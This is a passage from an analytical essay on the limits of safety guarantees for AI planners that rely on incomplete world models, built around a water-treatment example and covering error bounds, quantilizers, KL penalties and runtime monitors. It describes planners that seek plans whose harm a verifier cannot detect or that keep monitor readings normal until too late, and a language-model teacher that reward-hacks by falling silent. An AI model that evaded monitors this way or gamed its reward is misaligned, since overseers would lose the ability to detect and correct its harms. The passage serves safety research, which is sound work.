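A's upper figure is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.0298. Both ranges contain the true value, and maximin now selects A. The verifier would still reject both disinfectants, since both upper figures exceed the limit of 0.01.

Maximin chose A because the engineers knew that B was untried and gave its unmodelled causes a wider interval. If they had used [0, 0.01] for both disinfectants, B's upper figure would have been only 0.011, and maximin would have chosen B. If they had used [0, 1] for both, the two would have tied. Maximin would still favour A if the engineers ruled out B being certain to harm people, as long as they allowed B's unmodelled causes a chance of more than about 0.029 of doing so.

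Walley's work also offers a way to set the ranges from records. After $n$ years, $m$ of them bad, the range is

$$\left[\frac{m}{n+s},\ \frac{m+s}{n+s}\right],$$

where $s$ controls how slowly the range narrows. With no records, the range is [0, 1]. With $s = 1$, the engineers would need 99 years without unexplained illness to justify the range of [0, 0.01] for A. With only 50 such years, A's upper figure for illness rises to about 0.04, still far below B's. But as with a radius based on records, counting the years of B in towns with plastic pipes would lead the engineers to choose B.

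All of this assumes that the model has a variable for illness. Appel and Kosoy's learner calculates its reward from its action and the outcome it observes, and its hypotheses are about those outcomes. A partial hypothesis can therefore allow for a missing route to illness by leaving open how people fall ill, but only if the outcome includes illness. If the outcome is only the level of by-products, B earns a good reward even in a year when it poisons the town, and the learner can still have low regret.

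A general suspicion of new chemicals would help for a while even then. The engineers could set the probability range for high by-products under B at [0, 1], and maximin would choose A. But if the plant ever tried B, each year of low by-products would narrow the range again.

A reward could instead depend on facts that no sensor records. davidad mentions an extension called infra-Bayesian physicalism, which defines what is desirable in terms of valuable computations. Someone would still have to define the harm in the theory's terms. davidad considers the approach philosophically promising, but expects AI policies based on it would not satisfy conservative safety properties.

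### Leaving human behaviour open

davidad also wanted to use Knightian uncertainty to stop an AI system from controlling people. In a later summary of his plan, he proposed penalising a policy for how far it makes the world diverge from the status quo, meaning the course of events in which no powerful AI system acts. On its own, such a penalty rewards control. If the forecast is that Maria will drink tap water, the surest way to avoid divergence is to make her drink it. davidad therefore wanted the world model to be highly uncertain, in the Knightian sense, about human decisions. He argued that the best way to limit the largest possible divergence would then be to leave people alone.

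Whether this works depends on how the model compares the two courses of events. Suppose Maria may choose tap or bottled water, and the divergence is 1 if her choice with the AI differs from her choice in the status quo.

| Maria's choice in the status quo | Largest divergence if the AI leaves her alone | Largest divergence if it makes her drink tap water |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed forecast of tap water | 1 | 0 |
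| Unknown, but the same as she would freely make with the AI | 0 | 1 |
| Unknown, and unrelated to her choice with the AI | 1 | 1 |

The penalty protects Maria only if the model assumes she would freely make the same choice with or without the AI. But a useful AI changes the situations people respond to. If it cleans up the water supply, Maria may switch from bottled to tap water for a good reason, and her switch would count as divergence.

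A critic of the plan argued that an AI system that achieves anything will have countless side effects on the future, and asked how davidad would define divergence so that the penalty permits those effects but still forbids propaganda. The critic was especially worried about AI-generated arguments that leave people effectively insane, and doubted that anyone could specify this catastrophe without first specifying human values.

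davidad replied that the AI would only have to argue that its plan meets a specification, and that people would settle the moral questions beforehand, while drafting it. He also argued that if the model says little about how people respond to language, the search for a plan will not be drawn to propaganda. Somebody could replace it with a detailed model of the human nervous system, but he counted that as misuse.

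This is a good argument that the planner will not manipulate people deliberately, because it cannot choose a message for an effect that its model does not predict. It is a weaker argument against accidental influence. In the persuasion experiments, conversations with more factual claims changed people's views more, so a system that only tries to be informative could change many minds. A model that allows every reaction to every message also gives all messages the same worst case, so it cannot help the planner avoid the harmful ones.

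Another commenter suggested scoring each plan as if the irrelevant variables had kept their status-quo values. The AI would then gain nothing by controlling Maria's choice, but it would have no reason to preserve it either. Divergence also measures only differences the model records, so it could miss the lead at the water plant.

### Belief reserved for the unforeseen

Instead of a range, the engineers could assign a definite probability to causes that nobody has thought of. Philosophers call the claim that none of the listed hypotheses is true the *catch-all hypothesis*. Let $c$ be its probability and $h$ the yearly chance of harm under B if it is true. The overall chance of harm under B is then

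$$0.001(1-c) + ch.$$

The verifier certifies B only if $c$ is at most about 0.009 when $h$ is 1, or 0.03 when $h$ is 0.3. The certificate therefore depends on $h$ and $c$, which cannot be calculated from the plant's model.

These numbers are hard to correct with evidence. To update $c$ after a year without illness, the engineers need to know how probable such a year is if the catch-all is true, but the catch-all contains no mechanism from which to calculate this. They can avoid the problem by setting $c$ to zero, but then they have no probability to reassign to lead contamination when somebody mentions it.

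In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for that moment, *reverse Bayesianism*. When people become aware of a new possibility, they should keep the relative probabilities of the old ones the same. Before anyone thinks of lead, the plant's model gives high by-products a probability of 0.001 under B and low by-products 0.999. Suppose the engineers then learn about lead and give it a probability of $w$. The rule requires them to multiply both old figures by $1-w$:

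| Outcome under B | Before | After, if $w = 0.3$ | After, if $w = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| High by-products, no lead | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.000999 |
| Low by-products, no lead | 0.999 | 0.6993 | 0.998001 |
| Lead | not considered | 0.3 | 0.001 |

Both versions obey the rule, since the ratio of the first two rows is always 1 to 999. With $w = 0.3$, the table matches reality. With $w = 0.001$, B's chance of harm is about 0.002, and the verifier certifies B. The rule does not determine $w$ even after the discovery, so the engineers cannot use it to decide how much probability to set aside beforehand.

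The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in 2021 that even the ratios should sometimes change, because a new possibility can change how people interpret old evidence. Suppose many people who drink the town's water fall ill, and the engineers conclude that by-product levels must be high. Then somebody points out that lead could also cause the illness. Low levels should become more probable relative to high levels, since they no longer conflict with the evidence. This is a convincing objection to reverse Bayesianism as a general rule, but like reverse Bayesianism, it concerns what to believe once somebody has mentioned lead.

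A machine can also look for what its model lacks, as a household robot does in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). If someone asks for a heated chicken burger and the robot's model contains no burger, the robot uses a language model to guess where one might be, then plans actions that test the guess while making progress on the task. It can also test guesses about the effects of its actions, such as what pressing a button does.

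The robot starts looking because something it needs for its goal is missing, but an unforeseen harm usually doesn't prevent a system from reaching its goal. The water plant can meet its by-product target even if its model leaves out lead, so a system like the robot would have no reason to look for lead.

The best evidence for $c$ is probably a track record. If 2 of 40 comparable changes in water treatment had caused harm in some unforeseen way, the engineers might set $c$ at 0.05. With $h$ at 0.3, B's chance of harm would be about 0.016, and the verifier would reject B. The engineers would have to judge which changes were comparable, and the count would leave out any harm that nobody had traced to its cause. For a catastrophe that kills everyone, the count would always be zero, because nobody would survive to record one.

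## Bounds on model error, and how choosing plans by the model breaks them

Engineers who can't list what their model omits could still try to bound its overall error. If they knew that its predictions were never off by more than some small amount, they could add a margin to the verified chance of harm, whatever the cause of the error. Reinforcement-learning researchers have proved several bounds of this kind, but to use them engineers need a figure for the model's error. A figure that is right for most plans can be badly wrong for the plan that an AI system picks.

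### How one-step errors add up

Suppose a model predicts the world one step at a time, and for every state and action its predicted distribution is within total-variation distance $e$ of the true one. Then the model's probability for any event in the next step differs from the true probability by at most $e$.

To extend this to $n$ steps, imagine running the model and the world side by side from the same state, with the same AI system choosing the actions. Two distributions at a distance of $e$ have a share $1-e$ of their probability in common. One can therefore pair up the random draws so that both runs move to the same next state with probability at least $1-e$. If they have agreed so far, the same is true of the next step, so they agree on all $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-e)^n$. A harmful event $H$ can happen in one run and not the other only if the runs have parted, which gives

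$$\left|P_W(H \mid \pi) - P_M(H \mid \pi)\right| \le 1-(1-e)^n \le ne.$$

The best-known result of this type is the *simulation lemma* (Kearns and Singh, 2002). *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses the overlap between the two distributions to derive the tightest possible version.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar formula in a footnote, replying to the objection that the world is too complex to model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $e$ per step, and a verifier proves that a policy meets the specification in the model, then the policy should meet it in reality with probability at least $(1-e)^n$ over $n$ steps. For 10,000 steps, the formula gives the following bounds.

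| Error per step | Guaranteed probability of meeting the specification |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00005 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.90 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.99 |

A controller that acts once a second takes 10,000 steps in under three hours. To guarantee 0.99 for a year, its engineers would have to keep the error per step to about one in three billion.

A better proof cannot relax these requirements. Suppose every step carries a chance $e$ of a fatal accident that the model leaves out. The true probability of surviving $n$ steps is then $(1-e)^n$, while the model's estimate is 1. Lobel and Parr use a similar example to prove that their bound is tight. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that any improvement must come from how people train the model.

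The possible error in a running total is also large. If a system can cause at most one unit of damage per step, and $e$ is one in 10,000, then under Lobel and Parr's formula the model's expected total damage over 10,000 steps can be wrong by up to 3,679 units.

In practice, the bound is often too pessimistic, because it treats every error as if it led to harm. A model that is wrong about the colour of the pipes has a large $e$ and may still be safe to use. Engineers with a sound overapproximation don't need $e$ at all, but to know that it is sound, they again have to know that it leaves nothing out.

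### What the error has to include

The bound covers an omitted channel even if nobody has identified it, provided that $e$ includes its effect. In the version of the water plant with the missing route, the model gives illness under disinfectant B a yearly probability of 0.001, but the true probability is 0.3007, so $e$ is 0.2997. Over ten years of B, the model gives a probability of 0.01 for at least one harmful year. Adding the margin for ten steps raises this to 0.98, just above the true probability of 0.97. An engineer who knew $e$ would not have certified B, even without knowing what caused the error.

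The bound offers no protection against the missing variable, because the model is exactly right about by-products and $e$ is zero. Kearns and Singh define distance only between processes with the same set of states, so the comparison leaves out any difference that the model's states cannot express.

The bound on $e$ also has to hold for every history that leads to a state. Suppose B releases a little lead each year and people fall ill only after it has built up in their bodies. The model might then predict illness correctly in B's first year and badly in its tenth, even though it represents the plant as being in the same state in both years.

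### Why past data do not reveal the error

Under disinfectant A, the model's yearly probability of harm equals the true probability, 0.02, so the error is zero. Under B, the error is about 0.3. All of the plant's records were collected under A. As they accumulate, the engineers' estimate of the error approaches zero, and the engineers become more confident in a figure that is wrong for B. Setting some records aside to test the model would not help, because those were also collected under A.

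Kearns and Singh's learning algorithm avoids this mistake by counting a state as "known" only after trying every action there many times. By that standard, even the current state of a plant that has only ever used A is unknown. The algorithm merges all unknown states into one extra state, to which it assigns zero reward. A cautious planner could use this construction to avoid anything untested, and at the water plant it would avoid B.

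But the algorithm was built to learn, so it also experiments, which carries the same dangers as it does for a low-regret learner. When it cannot get enough reward in the known states, it calculates how to reach the unknown ones quickly.

Even if every action were safe to try, ruling out very small errors would take a great deal of testing. Engineers would need about three million trials of one action in one state, with no failures, to be 95 percent confident that the model fails there less than once in a million trials. They would have to repeat this for every other combination of action and state. The trials must also come from the conditions in which the system will operate, as with a radius based on records.

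*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the maximum error over all states and actions is hard to assess in practice. It describes a second version of the simulation lemma that uses the average error on the available data, plus a penalty for the difference between the policy that produced the data and the policy under evaluation. At the water plant, one policy always uses A and the other always uses B. They never choose the same action, so the penalty is at its maximum and the bound allows any outcome, which is right for an untried disinfectant but makes the bound useless as a certificate. The survey adds that some developers run their learned models for fewer than ten steps at a time because errors compound quickly.

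Another version, in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023), averages the error over the states and actions that a policy visits in the model, so errors in situations the policy never reaches don't affect the average. But the average can differ between policies, so engineers who have measured it for one policy cannot assume it holds for another. This matters most when a computer searches through many policies and picks the one that looks best.

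### Three ways to pick a harmful plan

Suppose an AI system scores 10,000 plans with the world model and carries out the one with the highest score. Ten of the plans, or 0.1 percent, carry a harm that the model leaves out. Like the lead, this harm occurs with probability 0.3 under each of those ten plans. Averaged over all the plans, the model understates the chance of harm by only 0.0003.

A bound on the model's *largest* error would still hold for the plan the search selects, because it covers every plan. Lobel and Parr show that if the model is never wrong by more than some amount about the value of a policy, the policy it rates highest is worse than the true best by at most twice that amount. The model might overrate the first and underrate the second, but only by that amount each time. A bound on the average error gives no such guarantee, and how misleading it is depends on why the harmful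 plans score as they do.

If the harm is unrelated to the score, the winning plan has a 0.1 percent chance of being harmful, the same as a plan drawn at random. Searching a million plans instead of 10,000 would not change this.

The flaw that causes the harm may also raise the score. This probably happened when Washington changed its disinfectant. Chloramine is a weaker oxidant than chlorine, which helps explain both why it forms fewer by-products and why the protective crust in the pipes broke down. To see how strong the effect can be, suppose the scores of harmless plans follow a normal distribution and the flaw adds a fixed bonus, measured in standard deviations.

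| Bonus from the flaw | Chance that the winning plan is harmful |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 4 | over 99% |

With a bonus of 3, the risk also depends on how many plans the system considers. If it considered only 100 plans, the risk would be about 6 percent, because usually none of them would be harmful. Considering more plans raises the risk, even though the model and the share of harmful plans stay the same.

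The planner might also know things that the model leaves out. An AI system that has read chemistry textbooks may know that some disinfectants dissolve lead, even if the plant's engineers never put this in their model. If the system has something to gain from a plan that a complete model would rule out, it can search for plans whose danger the verifier cannot detect. The share of harmful plans then hardly matters, because one suitable plan among billions is enough if the planner can find it. Soares warned about this adversarial pressure in his comment on davidad's plan.

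### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Picking the option with the highest estimate tends to mean picking one that is overestimated, even when the errors are purely random. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider three options that are all worth zero. An analyst's estimates of them are right on average and have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option should expect it to be worth less than estimated. With 30 options the average overestimate is about 2, and with 10,000 it is nearly 4.

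The disappointment is smaller if some options really are better than others. In a simulation with a gap of one standard deviation between the options, the analyst picked the best one 73 percent of the time and overestimated it by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave the average overestimate as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected.

A statistics blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), points out that the curse lies in the overoptimistic estimate, and that the decision may be perfectly good. This is less reassuring for a verifier, which has to compare an estimate with a fixed limit, than for someone who only has to choose between options. Suppose the plant considers 1,000 slightly different ways of dosing A, each with a true yearly chance of harm of 0.02. The model's estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Any one option has only a 2.3 percent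 chance of appearing to meet the limit of 0.01, but about 23 of the 1,000 will appear to meet it, and the lowest estimate will typically be around 0.004.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The analyst moves each estimate towards the typical value for similar options, and moves it further if estimates of that kind tend to be inaccurate. This works well for the dosing schemes, where the engineers can learn how large the errors usually are. It would not work for B if the engineers judged the likely size of its error from their experience with A.

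A model's errors can also systematically favour the wrong option. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that write machine-learning programs and use predictions to decide which one to run. In one example, each program's log has one bit that records success and ten irrelevant bits. The first program succeeds 80 percent of the time, and each of its irrelevant bits is 1 with probability 0.1. The second succeeds 30 percent of the time, and each of its irrelevant bits is 1 with probability 0.9. A simple model that must use one probability for every bit in a program's log fits the data best with about 0.16 for the first program and 0.85 for the second. Choosing the program with the higher predicted success rate therefore selects the worse one every time.

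Lee and colleagues find that considering more candidates is a poor substitute for a better predictor. In an idealised calculation, a judge that correctly compares two programs 61.5 percent of the time needs 907 candidates to do as well as a judge that is right 79.4 percent of the time and has eight candidates. When they gave three real agents a fast selector that was right on 56 percent of pairs, all three scored lower. They are promoting their own alternative to predictive models, but the calculation does not depend on it.

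### What an incomplete objective does to the rest

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes conditions under which a flaw nearly always raises the score. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, and limited resources prevent all of them from increasing together. A robot receives an objective that includes only some of these attributes and keeps improving the world by that measure.

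Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute that the objective leaves out is at its lowest possible value. If one of those attributes were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome isn't necessarily bad overall. Their second theorem applies if the possible states with at least a given level of overall value always form a closed and bounded set. This rules out, for example, making up for the complete loss of one attribute with ever larger amounts of another. Under this condition, optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes overall value below any given level, as long as the omitted attributes can fall far enough.

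They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but give the system only the first two as goals. The total value rises at first, then falls below where it started as the system sacrifices more and more diversity and well-being.

The theorems are about objectives, but a safety specification that has no term for lead is incomplete in the same way. For example, a plant that minimises its costs while keeping by-products below a limit will spend nothing on replacing old pipes. The theorems assume that the omitted attributes compete with the measured ones for resources and that the optimisation continues indefinitely, so they give no reason to expect a harm that the planner could avoid without using any resources.

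### Circuits that used unmodelled physics

Experiments with electronic circuits show how far a search can go beyond its designers' model. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used an evolutionary algorithm to find a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one. The circuit ran on a chip whose internal connections a computer can rearrange. The algorithm generated many arrangements, tested each one on the real chip, and bred new ones from the best. According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021), this produced a working circuit after thousands of generations, without a clock or any external components.

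Some cells of the finished circuit had no connection leading to the working part, yet the circuit performed worse when these cells were held at a constant value. They must have influenced the other cells through some physical effect that a wiring diagram doesn't show. An engineer who checked the design against the diagram would have removed them as unnecessary.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal of its own. The algorithm instead built a radio that picked up a signal from its surroundings. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that even the circuits that followed the rules were often too obscure for Bird and Layzell to analyse.

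No algorithm in these experiments used any knowledge of physics or searched for gaps in a model. Selection kept the unmodelled effects because they improved measured performance, just as it keeps a harmful flaw that raises a plan's score. But the score came from real hardware, and in a simulator without radio waves, a radio could not have raised it. FoAM's *adaptive machines* similarly argues, in its account of the experiment, that only physical systems in the real world can develop new kinds of sensor. The circuits are therefore good evidence about AI systems that learn from real results, but weaker evidence about a planner that uses only a model. Such a planner would tend to exploit mistakes in the simulator, and its designs might fail when built.

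### Relieving the pressure to optimise

If the danger comes from choosing the highest-scoring plan, a system could instead accept a plan that scores well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". Once a plan keeps the modelled chance of harm below the limit, the system gains nothing by lowering it further. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several works that discuss limiting optimisation as a safeguard.

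Suppose again that there are 10,000 plans and the flaw adds a bonus of 3, so that the top plan is harmful with probability 86 percent. If the system instead chooses at random among all plans that reach a score met by one in ten harmless plans, the risk falls to about 1 percent. If only one harmless plan in a thousand reaches the required score, the risk is about 32 percent. Choosing at random therefore reduces the risk much less when the specification is hard to satisfy.

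At the water plant, the specification forces the bad choice because only B meets the limit of 0.01. A planner that accepts the first satisfactory option will therefore choose B, as will one that looks for the best option.

Users will also want more from a system than safety. Dalrymple's original thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme called for demonstrations that outperform existing operations. A system that looks for the cheapest or fastest plan among those that meet the specification is optimising again. Its search then favours flaws that cut costs, just as a search for the safest plan favours flaws that raise the safety score.

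### Keeping the planner inside the model

A planner that relies only on the model cannot deliberately target anything the model leaves out, an argument davidad has made about manipulation. This answers the worry that a planner will seek out gaps in the model, but it does not help when a flaw in the model happens to raise a plan's score.

A useful planner that knows so little is also hard to build. Dalrymple's thesis proposed adapting a powerful pretrained AI model into the autonomous system, and such models learn from enormous amounts of human text, so they would very likely know about lead pipes. Engineers could instead train a planner from scratch inside the world model, under the conditions that davidad set for a sealed computation, but would lose the abilities that made the pretrained model attractive.

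### Monitoring and safe modes

Another reply, proposed by supporters of formal verification, is to use runtime monitoring with a trusted backup. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, monitors would test whether the model's assumptions about roads, weather and other drivers still hold. The backup has to meet only a smaller, core specification, and its own model makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

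This can improve the bound considerably. Let $m$ be the probability that the monitor and the backup fail to prevent harm after the world has departed from the model. The margin for model error then shrinks to

$$m\left(1-(1-e)^n\right).$$

With an error of one in 10,000 per step over 10,000 steps, the original margin is 0.63, which is useless. If $m$ is 0.01, the margin is only 0.0063.

At the water plant with the missing route, a single year of illness would be a good reason to switch back to A, because such a year is about 300 times as probable under the true figure for B as under the model's. The town would then suffer one bad year instead of about three every decade, though A could serve as the backup only if the core specification allowed a yearly chance of harm of 0.02. A monitor that measured lead in the water might prevent even that one bad year, but only if someone had thought to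 measure lead. With the missing variable, a monitor of by-products would never raise an alarm.

In the example of the unmodelled fatal accident, every observation matches the model until the accident happens, so $m$ is 1 and monitoring does not help. A monitor can help only if the route to harm produces a visible sign early enough for the backup to act. For an omitted channel, nobody can calculate in advance how likely that is. A planner that has information missing from the model, and knows what the monitor measures, can also choose a plan that keeps every reading normal until it is too late to stop.

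## Guarantees that do not depend on the world model

If an AI system acts exactly as a plant's experienced operators would have acted in the same circumstances, its expected harm equals theirs, whatever causes the harm. But it is also no more useful than they are. Researchers have looked for ways to let a system depart from familiar behaviour while keeping some of this protection. The resulting guarantees are based on what people or nature have already done, so in principle they can cover a harm that nobody has described.

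### The quantilizer bound

Let $D(a)$ be the probability that a *reference policy*, a way of acting that people know from experience to be safe, chooses action $a$. A *quantilizer* ranks the actions by their score in the world model and keeps the highest-scoring ones until their total probability under $D$ reaches a chosen fraction $q$. It then picks one of these at random, with probability proportional to $D(a)$. Jessica Taylor proposed the method at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation that summarised her work in *New paper* (2015).

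Restricting the choice to a fraction $q$ makes each remaining action at most $1/q$ times as likely as before, so the quantilizer's probabilities satisfy $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$. Let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the expected harm from action $a$. Then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the reference policy's. Applying the method doesn't require knowing $c$, which can measure harm that the world model has no variable for.

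Suppose the water plant's past operators chose disinfectant B 0.1 percent of the time and disinfectant A otherwise. Their yearly chance of causing lead harm was 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003. With $q = 0.1$, the bound caps the new policy's chance at 0.003. The quantilizer reaches this cap exactly, because B has the best score in the model and the quantilizer therefore chooses it 1 percent of the time, ten times as often as the operators did. A planner that always picked the treatment with the best score would use B every year and cause lead harm with a yearly probability of 0.3.

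*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no other method with the same guarantee gets a higher expected score. A policy that chose some action more than $1/q$ times as often as the reference does would exceed the cap if the unknown harm came from that action alone. Every action therefore has a maximum permitted probability, and a quantilizer is the best policy within those limits because it gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as it can.

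The guarantee also depends on $c$ never being negative. If the model leaves out benefits as well as harms, the two can cancel in the operators' average, and a quantilizer may then pick mostly the harmful actions. Carey shows that if omitted effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the reference keeps any guarantee. Engineers can avoid this problem by counting only harms, such as cases of illness, and giving no credit for hidden benefits.

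A less obvious assumption is that an action does the same harm whoever chooses it. Suppose the operators used B only in districts where they knew the pipes were plastic, but recorded only their choices and not the reason for them. They caused no lead harm, so a limit of ten times their harm is also zero. But a quantilizer that uses B 1 percent of the time without regard to the pipes can cause lead harm with a probability of up to 0.003.

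### What the bound costs in performance

At the water plant, quantilization achieves very little. The true yearly chance of harm from all causes is 0.0203 under the old operators and 0.0228 under the quantilizer. The bound limits the damage from a misleading score, but the operators had only one good option and already used it almost all the time.

Quantilization is more useful if the reference policy varies a lot and the score is a good guide to quality. If the scores of the reference policy's actions follow a normal distribution, the trade-off is as follows.

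| $q$ | Average score, in standard deviations above the reference | Cap on unforeseen harm, relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1,000 |

Each tenfold increase in the cap gives a smaller improvement than the one before. A quantilizer also takes only actions that the reference policy sometimes takes, so it cannot make a truly new discovery.

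Carey tested quantilizers on three simple simulated tasks where the score given to the system differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a one-legged robot should hop forward, but its score measured how far it leaned. Conventional learning systems got high scores on all three tasks but did badly by the designer's standard. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations did better than them on every task, but clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with $q = 0.01$. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task to meet the conditions of the theorem.

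*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects this family of methods. It argues that optimising less strongly restricts a system's planning everywhere, even where that planning would do no harm, and so is unlikely to be worth the loss. How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, as an author notes in a reply to comments on Forethought's newsletter.

### Harms that need many actions together

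The bound covers a single choice. If a system makes many choices and each causes separate harm, the expected total harm is still at most $1/q$ times the reference's. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to long sequences of decisions under a similar assumption.

Some harms result only from a combination of actions. Suppose one week of a strong dose of disinfectant is harmless, but ten such weeks in a row ruin the pipes. The operators choose the strong dose one week in ten, at random, so the probability that they choose it in every week of a given ten-week period is $10^{-10}$. If the model rates the strong dose highest, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ chooses it every week and is certain to ruin the pipes. The quantilizer makes a strong dose in any one week only ten times more likely, but makes ten in a row ten billion times more likely.

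The engineers could instead treat a whole year's schedule as one action and sample from the best tenth of the schedules that operators might have followed. The cap for any harm within the year, including harm from combinations of weekly choices, is then a factor of ten. But a schedule from the best tenth usually scores much lower than one made of 52 weekly choices that are each in the best tenth. If the weekly scores are independent and normally distributed, the yearly method gets only about a seventh of the improvement.

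### Staying close to an imitation of people

Developers of language models often use a related method. They first train a model to predict human text, then train it further to earn a reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one, multiplied by a weight $\beta$. As *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves, the best policy under this penalty is

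$$\pi(a) \propto D(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta},$$

where $r(a)$ is the reward. Two actions with the same reward therefore keep the ratio they had in the reference policy, so a hidden harm that is unrelated to reward becomes no more common relative to equally rewarded alternatives. But the method does amplify a flaw that raises the reward. Suppose, as before, that 0.1 percent of plans carry a flaw that adds a bonus of three standard deviations. If $\beta$ is one standard deviation, the odds of a harmful plan rise by a factor of $e^3$, to about 2 percent. If $\beta$ is half a standard deviation, the risk is about 29 percent.

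Both methods need a reference policy, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted one would come from. In practice, the reference policy is usually a model trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that using such a model in place of a trusted policy can remove the protection.

An imitator's training data cannot show that people would never take an action, so the imitator may give some probability to actions they never take. Suppose the operators never use B, but an imitation of them gives B a probability of 1 percent. This is an excellent imitation by the usual measure, since the KL divergence of the operators from it is only 0.01 nats. Yet a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ that uses the imitation as its reference may choose B 10 percent of the time and cause lead harm with probability 0.03, compared with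 zero for the operators. Even if the imitation diverges little from the operators, and the new system diverges little from the imitation, the new system can diverge greatly from the operators. Here the KL divergence of the system from the operators is infinite, because the system sometimes does something that they never do.

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that assigns probability to every policy a computer could carry out, with more initial probability for shorter programs. For every model of how people behave, these policies include a twin that behaves identically until some event first happens, and from then on pursues the AI system's objective almost perfectly. If the twin's program is $\Delta$ bits longer, its probability is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's. Both fit any data from before the event equally well. When the event happens,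 the system can therefore start pursuing its objective near-optimally while diverging from the imitator by at most $\Delta$ bits in total, even if no human would ever act that way. $\Delta$ may be small if the objective and the event are simple. If the objective is incomplete, pursuing it near-optimally may be disastrous.

The guarantee for the pessimistic agent used the same device, with a twin world that turns fatal after a new event. That twin made the agent more careful, but in an imitation of people, the twin loosens the limits on what the agent may do.

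More training data barely helps. As the record grows, fewer simple events remain unprecedented, and $\Delta$ has to include a description of one of them. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with the unprecedented road conditions that developers of self-driving cars keep encountering despite enormous datasets.

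Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model, Mixtral, to play a teacher in a written conversation. It earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive, and it had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program rated this silence as neutral, so silence was a safe way to collect reward. With 10 nats, the teacher was moderately successful at becoming silent. That budget is enough to make a one-in-22,000 event certain, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student in this way. Becoming silent used most of the budget and staying silent used little, so the teacher was as silent in longer conversations as in shorter ones, and sometimes more so.

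The experiment supports one step of the argument, that a system can easily redirect an imitation towards simple behaviour that the people it imitates would hardly ever show. It doesn't show that this behaviour will be a dangerous plan for gaining reward, and a silent teacher is not a catastrophe. The theorem describes an imitator that nobody can build.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it, and the remaining probability is the chance that it asks for help. If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, staying close to this imitator is at least as restrictive as staying close to the person. Nobody knows how to compute the imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on a handful of models instead where a catastrophe is possible.

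Later research has mostly judged the KL penalty by its effect on performance. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports that if the best policy is far from the reference, a penalty strong enough to stop a system from exploiting its reward often blocks the wanted improvements too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a similar problem with weak reference policies. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) finds that the penalty is unnecessary, and even lowers performance, if the reward model is designed to underestimate unfamiliar answers. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), some recent language-model projects leave the penalty out. These results do not rebut the theorem, because a comparison of average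 quality, such as how often judges prefer one system's answers, would hardly register a harm that occurs once in a million conversations.

### Experiments that nature has already done

Sometimes people have no record of an action, but nature has done something similar for billions of years. Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) began work, some people feared that it might create tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth. Standard theory predicts that any such black holes would evaporate almost instantly. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) examines what would happen if that theory were wrong.

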